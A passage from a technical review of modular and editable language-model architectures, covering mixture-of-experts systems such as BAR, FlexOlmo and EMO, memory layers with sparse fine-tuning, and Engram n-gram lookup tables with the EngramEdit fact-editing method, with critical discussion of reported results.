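BAR's lead over continued training and over retraining without mid-training is hard to attribute to modularity, because BAR's math and code experts received mid-training and neither baseline did. Full retraining, which included mid-training, beat BAR by 1.4 points overall and by almost ten on code. Morrison and colleagues argue that training experts separately prevents later reinforcement learning on math and code from reducing safety. The safety scores are consistent with this, but the differences are small.

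BAR's main weakness is chat, where it scored 38.7 compared with the original assistant's 48.9, even though the anchor expert is meant to preserve the assistant's abilities. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, but only by about half as much.

The skills are not confined to their experts either. Adding the math expert alone raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5 and the code score from 11.8 to 20.2, probably in part because its training data included general examples. Deleting the safety expert would therefore not return the model to its original behaviour, which makes BAR much better suited to replacing experts than to removing them.

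BAR's main attraction is that it requires less training. A developer who adds four domains one after another and retrains on everything each time does 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domain runs. With BAR, the developer does four, plus some brief router training.

### EMO: letting documents define the groups

FlexOlmo and BAR require someone to choose the domains in advance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets the groups of experts form during pretraining, using only the fact that a document is usually about one thing. It routes all the tokens in a document to experts from a shared pool, made up of those with the highest average probability across the document.

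Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and a two-token document gets a pool of two experts. The router's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for the first token and (0.1, 0.35, 0.1, 0.45) for the second. The averages are (0.3, 0.325, 0.1, 0.275), so the pool contains experts 1 and 2. The second token would have used expert 4 but has to use expert 2 instead. Over many documents, this restriction rewards the router for sending related text to the same group of experts.

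Load balancing could easily undo this by spreading each document over all the experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore compute the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, so that different documents use different experts. They also vary the pool size at random, which lets the finished model work with subsets of many sizes.

The researchers trained EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters of which 1 billion are active per token, and a standard mixture of experts of the same design on the same 1 trillion tokens. For each subject in a test, they ranked the experts by how much the router used them on a few examples, kept the top ones and discarded the rest. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, they lost about 3 and 15 points. The standard model's losses are large because it scored only 42.4% on MMLU with all its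 experts, and guessing gives 25%.

With every expert available, the two models performed similarly, though the standard model scored slightly higher on four of five benchmarks. Their experts had specialized very differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups had themes such as health or US politics, while the standard model's groups were closer to grammatical categories, such as prepositions and definite articles.

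A quarter of the experts was enough for a subject in this test, but deleting that quarter might not remove the subject, because other experts and the attention layers may hold much of the same knowledge. The groups must also overlap, since 16 MMLU subjects with 32 experts each make 512 places for 128 experts, an average of four groups per expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups to block unwanted content, but they have not tested this.

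In a first attempt at replacement, Ai2 fine-tuned a 32-expert subset of its EMO model separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset did on its own. The announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), still lists updating modules without disrupting the full model as an open question.

### When separate training can beat joint training

Critics of modularity expect joint training to win because it lets functions share weights. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, try to establish when the opposite holds. They take several frozen experts πₖ, each trained on its own dataset, and combine them with a gate g that weights the experts for each text x:

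π_g(x) = Σ g(x, k) πₖ(x)

Let qₖ be the distribution of texts in dataset k, and q_λ the mixture in which dataset k has the share λₖ. For any single model π,

Σ λₖ KL(qₖ ‖ π) = KL(q_λ ‖ π) + JSD

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence from each dataset to the mixture. It measures how different the datasets are and doesn't depend on the model. So even a model that fits the mixture perfectly has an average error equal to the JSD.

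For the gated model, Cortes and colleagues prove that some gate satisfies

KL(q_λ ‖ π_g) ≤ log Σ exp(εₖ) − overlap − JSD

for every mixture. Here εₖ limits expert k's error on its own dataset, and the overlap term grows as the experts become harder to tell apart. Differences between datasets now reduce the bound. Cortes and colleagues conclude that the modular system must win whenever the largest εₖ is smaller than the JSD.

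That conclusion compares two different quantities. The JSD is a lower bound on the average error across separate datasets. The bound for the gated model is on its error on the mixture, where a perfect single model has zero error. The JSD lower bound also applies to the gated model, because the identity holds for any probability distribution.

In one of the paper's experiments, half the sequences count upwards and half count downwards, so the JSD is log 2, or about 0.69. A perfect single model and a gated model must both divide their probability between the two kinds of sequence, because each model's probabilities must sum to one. Any advantage of the gated model must therefore come from practical limits of joint training, such as limited capacity or conflicting gradients.

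The experiments suggest that such limits exist. On the counting task, the gated model beat single models trained on the exact test mixture when both rules were common. On real text, three 1.6-billion-parameter experts (for Wikipedia, code and educational web pages) had a combined loss of 4.73 per token, compared with 4.83 for one 4.9-billion-parameter model. But a loss of 4.73 means a perplexity of about 114, which suggests that none of these models had trained for long. The gate uses the whole text to set the weights, so it can't be used directly to write one token at a time. On the counting task, a router that used only earlier tokens did nearly as well.

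Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that a modular model won't always perform better. FlexOlmo's results suggest that the outcome depends on how much data and compute are available for joint training. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router tuning. A jointly trained mixture of experts averaged 46.3 with the same compute but half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute.

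### The remaining costs

Separate experts duplicate knowledge. Every private expert in FlexOlmo starts as a full copy of the public MLPs, including their mistakes. If the public model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the other seven experts may have the same error, and correcting the public expert won't correct them. Parnas wanted each decision that might change to sit in one module, but FlexOlmo copies general facts across its experts.

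The copies also make the model larger. FlexOlmo grew from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion, with 20 billion active per token. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish successor, FlexMoRE, that replaces most of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters. Its best version outperformed a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Adapters for reasoning needed a higher rank than those for knowledge, so the savings depend on what an expert is for.

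The shared layers still need maintenance, and changing them takes a lot of retraining. In BAR, upgrading the anchor model means retraining every domain expert. A FlexOlmo developer who improved the attention layers would probably face the same problem, since every data owner trained an expert to fit the old layers. Some of those owners may no longer have the data or want to take part.

Finally, an expert is only useful if the router sends it the right tokens. When BAR used three of its five experts per token instead of four, its overall score fell from 48.2 to 36.8 and its math score fell from 55.1 to 19.5. With one active expert, the math score was 12.2, below that of the original assistant. Either the router often fails to rank the math expert first, or that expert depends on the others.

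BAR's router also has to be retrained after each replacement, with examples from every domain. That is easy for one company but awkward for data owners who joined so they wouldn't have to share examples. FlexOlmo can skip this step, but its average score is then about one point lower. In both systems, a new expert can change which of the old experts the router selects, so an engineer who replaces the code expert still has to repeat the tests for math and safety.

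## Storing knowledge in lookup tables that can be rewritten

Replacing a whole expert to correct one fact, such as a person's birthplace, changes far more of the model than necessary. Several recent models have a much smaller unit to edit, an entry in a large table of learned vectors called conditional memory. The model fetches a few entries for each token. If an engineer knows which entries a fact uses, rewriting them might correct the fact without affecting the rest of the model. Whether this works depends mostly on the address, the rule that determines which entries are fetched for each token.

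### Memory layers

An MLP already pairs keys with values, but a single token can activate up to half of its neurons. A memory layer takes the place of an MLP, holds far more pairs, and uses only the few whose keys match best. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, write the lookup as

I = the k slots with the largest entries in Kq

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = s V_I

Here q is a query that the layer computes from the running vector. Each row of K holds one slot's key, and the same row of V holds its value. Softmax turns scores into positive proportions that sum to one. If k = 2 and the best two slots score 2 and 1, the proportions are 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer returns 0.73 times the first value plus 0.27 times the second. Attention works similarly, but it computes its keys and values afresh for every text. In a memory layer the keys and values are parameters, so training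 can store facts in them.

Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow. The layer in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) instead stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys each. Each pair of half-keys, one from each list, stands for one slot, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-keys' scores, so the best 32 slots must be among the 1,024 pairs formed from the best 32 half-keys in each list. The layer can therefore find them with 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors and 1,024 additions, without scoring the other million slots.

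These layers help most with factual questions. Berges and colleagues put three of them, sharing a million slots, into a model with 373 million parameters. Its TriviaQA score rose from 17.7 to 28.1, while a mixture-of-experts model with more total parameters scored 19.9. Replacing more than about three MLPs with these layers made the model worse, so the table can't do everything the MLPs do.

### Training only the slots that matter

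Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a memory layer to add facts to a finished model. Training every slot that a new text reads still caused forgetting, probably because some of those slots help with grammar and other general matters. They therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favours words common in one document and rare elsewhere:

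score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) × log((|B| + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads slot i. B is a set of background batches (1,000 batches of web text in the main experiments), and bᵢ is the number of them that read slot i at least once.

Suppose a new batch makes 10,000 reads. Slot 1 accounts for 200 of them and is read in 9 of the 1,000 background batches, so it scores 0.02 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.092. Slot 2 accounts for 500 reads but is read in 900 background batches, so it scores 0.05 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.005. Slot 1 ranks far higher although the new batch reads it less than half as often. A slot that every background batch reads scores zero. Training then changes only the values of the top-ranked slots.

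The main test used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer in place of the MLP in layer 12 of 22. Lin and colleagues taught it 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact. The sparse method, which limited training to 500 memory slots per batch, learned the facts at least as well as full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. Performance on a separate question set, NaturalQuestions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with low-rank adapters and 11% with the sparse method.

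The falls are relative to the starting score, which seems to have been only about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ordinary model. The sparse method also took plain gradient steps, while the other two used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. When Lin and colleagues also used plain steps for full fine-tuning, it scored 0.56 on the new facts and 0.05 on the held-out questions, compared with over 0.7 on the new facts for the sparse method. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less than the others, so the optimizer explains only part of the difference.

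Lin and colleagues also counted the slots that the model reads both on every paraphrase of a fact and on the question about it, and usually found between 100 and 500. For the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* is called Vienna, there were 169 such slots, but training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. Reading a slot is therefore weak evidence that the slot holds the fact, and a new fact needs far fewer slots than the model reads for it. The experiments were about adding facts. Correcting or removing an old one would require finding the slots and other weights where pretraining had stored it.

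### Adding memory to an existing model

Few released models have memory layers, so Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added them to Qwen2.5 0.5B in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026). They replaced three of the model's MLPs with untrained memory layers, trained these on general conversations until the model recovered, and then taught it new questions with the sparse method. They also tried ranking slots with a formula based on KL divergence, which preserved old knowledge better than TF-IDF on one dataset and worse on another. Full fine-tuning is a poor baseline in this study because the model barely learned the new questions that way.

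A month later, the same group ran a more careful comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the model on four-option medical exam questions, then tested it on those questions and on TriviaQA, and measured its perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better). All the memory layers in the table use the KL formula.

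| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory in place of three MLPs | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory beside the MLPs | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| The same, with trainable strength | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Discarding trained MLPs did damage that the recovery phase did not repair. Keeping them and adding memory beside them avoided nearly all the forgetting, but the model learned about half as much as with adapters. The version that could adjust the strength of its memory learned more but also forgot more. The study doesn't compare methods at equal gains on the medical questions, so a gentler adapter run might have produced similar results. Gupta and colleagues also say they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that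 of the recovery phase.

### Engram: addresses made of words

In a memory layer, the network computes the address, so an engineer has to run the model to see which slots a text uses. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which takes the address directly from the text. At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens, short sequences called n-grams. If each word is one token, the lookup at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" uses "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

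A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row. A hash function, a fixed calculation that scatters its inputs over a limited range of numbers, converts each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions, each with its own table, because two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the other seven. It joins all the fetched vectors into one long vector e and computes

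α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

output = α W_V e

Here h is the running vector, d is its number of entries, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. "Jordan" after "Michael" fetches the same vectors in an article about basketball and one about statistics, but the gate α can shrink their contribution if they don't fit the context. After a small step that mixes in nearby positions, the layer adds the result to the running vector.

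Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, both trained on the same data and using 3.8 billion parameters per token. One was an ordinary mixture of experts, while the other had fewer experts and an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters. The table raised the score on TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7 and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9. The larger gain on reasoning suggests that the table does more than store facts.

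Cheng and colleagues switched off the table's output in the trained Engram model. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the model had never run without the table and a component can be necessary for facts without containing them. Their other results suggest how this could happen. Layer 5 of the Engram model resembled layer 12 of the ordinary one, apparently because the lookup replaces work the early layers would otherwise do to recognize names and set phrases. If the table mainly helps the model identify "Diana, Princess of Wales", later layers may supply the facts about her, and switching off the table would still lower the factual scores.

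### Conditional memory in released models

Developers took up the idea within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a 552-billion-parameter backbone and another 196 billion Engram parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in n-gram tables. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduces LongCat-Flash-Lite, in which n-gram vectors make up 31.4 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters.

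Developers use these tables to add capacity without slowing the model much. Because the address depends only on the text, a computer can fetch the entries from ordinary memory before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues found that a table of 100 billion parameters slowed generation by less than 3%. For the Qwen model, enlarging the n-gram vocabulary kept lowering the loss, but accuracy on benchmarks levelled off. None of these developers built the tables for maintenance, although the tables may prove useful for it.

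### Writing facts into the table

Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, wrote facts about individual users into a small Engram model, changing about 16 table rows per fact. The loss on unrelated text rose by 0.00005 bits per byte. With a low-rank adapter for each user, it rose by 1.78, more than tripling. The table's small increase is more informative than the ratio of about 33,000 that Li reports, which is large because the table's increase is close to zero and the adapters were unusually destructive. An altered row has no effect until its n-gram appears, so the model processes text without that n-gram as before. Different users' facts mostly occupy different rows, so one table can hold facts about many users. The rows alone worked less well for indirect questions, and Li added one shared adapter to teach the model to reason from them.

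EngramEdit, by Cai and colleagues, corrects facts that the model already has. It adapts ROME's approach to the table in three steps.

1. *Find the target.* The model writes four paraphrases of the edit prompt. Gradient descent then finds a single vector δ that makes the new answer likely when added to the table's output at the subject's last token, in all five phrasings. Penalties keep δ small and discourage changes in how the model describes the subject in general.
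2. *List the entries.* For each phrasing, the editor records the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end at the subject's last token. A matrix A has a row for each phrasing and a column for each sequence, with a 1 where the phrasing uses the sequence and a 0 elsewhere.
3. *Divide the change among them.* The editor solves for all the entries in a batch of edits together.

The last step is a least-squares problem. Let the rows of U be the unknown changes to the entries, and let the rows of B be the targets δ. The editor minimizes

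‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The first term makes the changes add up to the target in every phrasing. The second penalizes large changes, with a higher λⱼ for sequences that are short or common and so likely to turn up in other texts. Setting the derivative to zero gives (AᵀA + Λ)U = AᵀB, where Λ has the λⱼ on its diagonal, and therefore

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

Suppose the edit is Maria Rossi's move to Birk, each word is one token, and the editor uses only sequences of two and three words. The phrasings "The employer of Maria Rossi is" and "The company that employs Maria Rossi is" share the two-word entry "Maria Rossi". The first also uses the three-word entry "of Maria Rossi", and the second uses "employs Maria Rossi". With a penalty of 1 on the two-word entry and 0.25 on each three-word entry, the solution adds 0.29δ to the two-word entry and 0.57δ to each three-word entry. Both phrasings then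 receive 0.86δ, which is less than the target of δ because of the penalties.

### How well the edits work

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table compares it with MoEEdit, which applies locate-then-edit to the experts of one layer, and with ordinary gradient training of the same kind of lookup-table entries. Scores are in percent.

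| Test | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| | MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| | Gradient training of entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| | EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| ZsRE | None | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| | MoEEdit | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| | Gradient training of entries | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| | EngramEdit | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

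On CounterFact, both methods that edit the table lost less than two points of specificity, so the table, rather than the least-squares solution, explains why the loss was so small. Much of EngramEdit's lead in generalization comes from its use of paraphrases. Adding the same paraphrases to gradient training of the table entries raised its generalization score from 59.1 to 90.7, and removing them from EngramEdit lowered its score from 97.0 to 75.0. MoEEdit did worse with the paraphrases.

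On ZsRE, however, MoEEdit had higher specificity than EngramEdit. Specificity there is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly, so it rises if an edit happens to correct a wrong answer. This partly explains MoEEdit's higher score, but EngramEdit also damaged more correct answers. In a separate count after 2,000 edits, EngramEdit had turned about 5% of all answers from right to wrong, or roughly one in eight of those that had been right before, compared with about 2% of all answers for MoEEdit. Editing a table therefore doesn't always do less damage than editing experts.

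After 5,000 CounterFact edits, only 49 had failed on the original prompt, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, each with just 100 questions. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Edited facts were also more useful in reasoning, provided that the model reasoned in writing. On 3,000 MQuAKE cases, which require combining two to four facts, EngramEdit's accuracy depended heavily on whether the model answered at once or wrote out its steps:

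| Facts to combine | EngramEdit, direct | EngramEdit, with steps | Fine-tuning, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Three | 2.8% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Four | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

This pattern occurs because the address depends on the words in the text. If an engineer has updated both Maria's employer and the city where Birk is based, the question "In which city is Maria Rossi's employer based?" can't trigger the entries for Birk, because it doesn't contain the word "Birk". If the model first writes "Maria Rossi works for Birk", the name is in the text and the next lookup finds the updated entries. Even with this step, the model failed on most questions.

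### The address follows the wording, not the fact

In the example with Maria Rossi, an engineer would want all questions about her employer, and no others, to use the new entries. But the entries a question uses depend on its n-grams, not its topic. "The firm that hired Maria Rossi is" concerns her employer but shares only the short entry with the two phrasings in the edit, so it receives 0.29δ. "The birthplace of Maria Rossi is" also uses "of Maria Rossi", so it receives the full 0.86δ, three times as much, although her birthplace hasn't changed.

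Four-word sequences would distinguish "employer of Maria Rossi" from "birthplace of Maria Rossi", but the entries for shorter sequences would still apply part of the change to both. As with ROME, only the choice of δ can protect her other facts. The specificity scores barely measure this kind of damage, because they come from questions about other subjects.

New wording causes the opposite failure, in which a prompt about the fact uses none of the entries the editor changed. This happened with about 2% of the held-out CounterFact paraphrases, which accounted for half of all failures on paraphrases. The 2% is small because CounterFact's paraphrases repeat the subject's name. A user might write "she", "Ms Rossi" or a misspelling, and none of these would trigger an entry for "Maria Rossi". Like a ROME edit, the change also works in only one direction.

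Shorter addresses would match more wordings, but they also match more unrelated text. When Cai and colleagues allowed edits to the entries for single tokens, specificity on CounterFact fell from 85.2% to 74.6%, and generalization did not improve. Memory layers are more flexible because their queries depend on the running vector, so paraphrases can lead to the same slots. However, an engineer can't determine the address from the text alone, and further training of earlier layers could change it.

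### Shared entries

Two facts can also share an entry. In the run with 5,000 edits, only 1.25% of the edited n-grams served more than one fact, but these affected 433 facts and accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on the original prompt. Sharing also causes most of the damage to other knowledge. Of the unrelated CounterFact questions that the model got wrong only after editing, 92% had triggered at least one changed entry.

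These figures leave out hash collisions, because EngramEdit doesn't overwrite the rows of the original table. It stores each change separately under the exact sequence of tokens and adds it to the table's output. Overwriting a row would also change the output for every unrelated sequence that shares it. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that such sharing makes the stored knowledge ambiguous, and proposes a larger table on disk in which phrases don't have to share rows. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that collisions may help training by forcing similar sequences to share a vector. That would be surprising, since a hash function ignores meaning, but if collisions do help, removing them to make the table easier to edit might make the model slightly worse.

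### Knowledge outside the table

Storing changes separately makes an edit easy to undo. Cai and colleagues tested this on 5,850 prompts where the edited model ranked the new answer above the old one. They disabled the changes belonging to each fact, fewer than five entries on average. This put the old answer back on top for 5,228 prompts, while disabling the same number of other entries did so for none. The new fact is thus almost entirely contained in a few known entries, which no method that edits MLP weights can achieve.

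The same experiment shows that the old fact was still in the model. EngramEdit outweighs it without erasing it, which is enough for a correction but not for a privacy request. Clearing the original entries for "Maria Rossi" might not remove the fact either, because nothing in pretraining stops the attention layers and the experts from also learning who her employer is. A developer could perhaps combine the table with gradient routing, so that only the table learns from certain texts, but the n-gram entries would then have to store everything in those texts, including information that depends on a whole paragraph.

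The evidence on editing also comes from one large model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. It averages its n-gram vectors with the ordinary word vector before the first layer, so changes to entries add together, as the least-squares formula assumes. The DeepSeek and Qwen models pass their n-gram vectors through gates, so changing an entry also changes how far its gate opens. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated tables but have not tested it.
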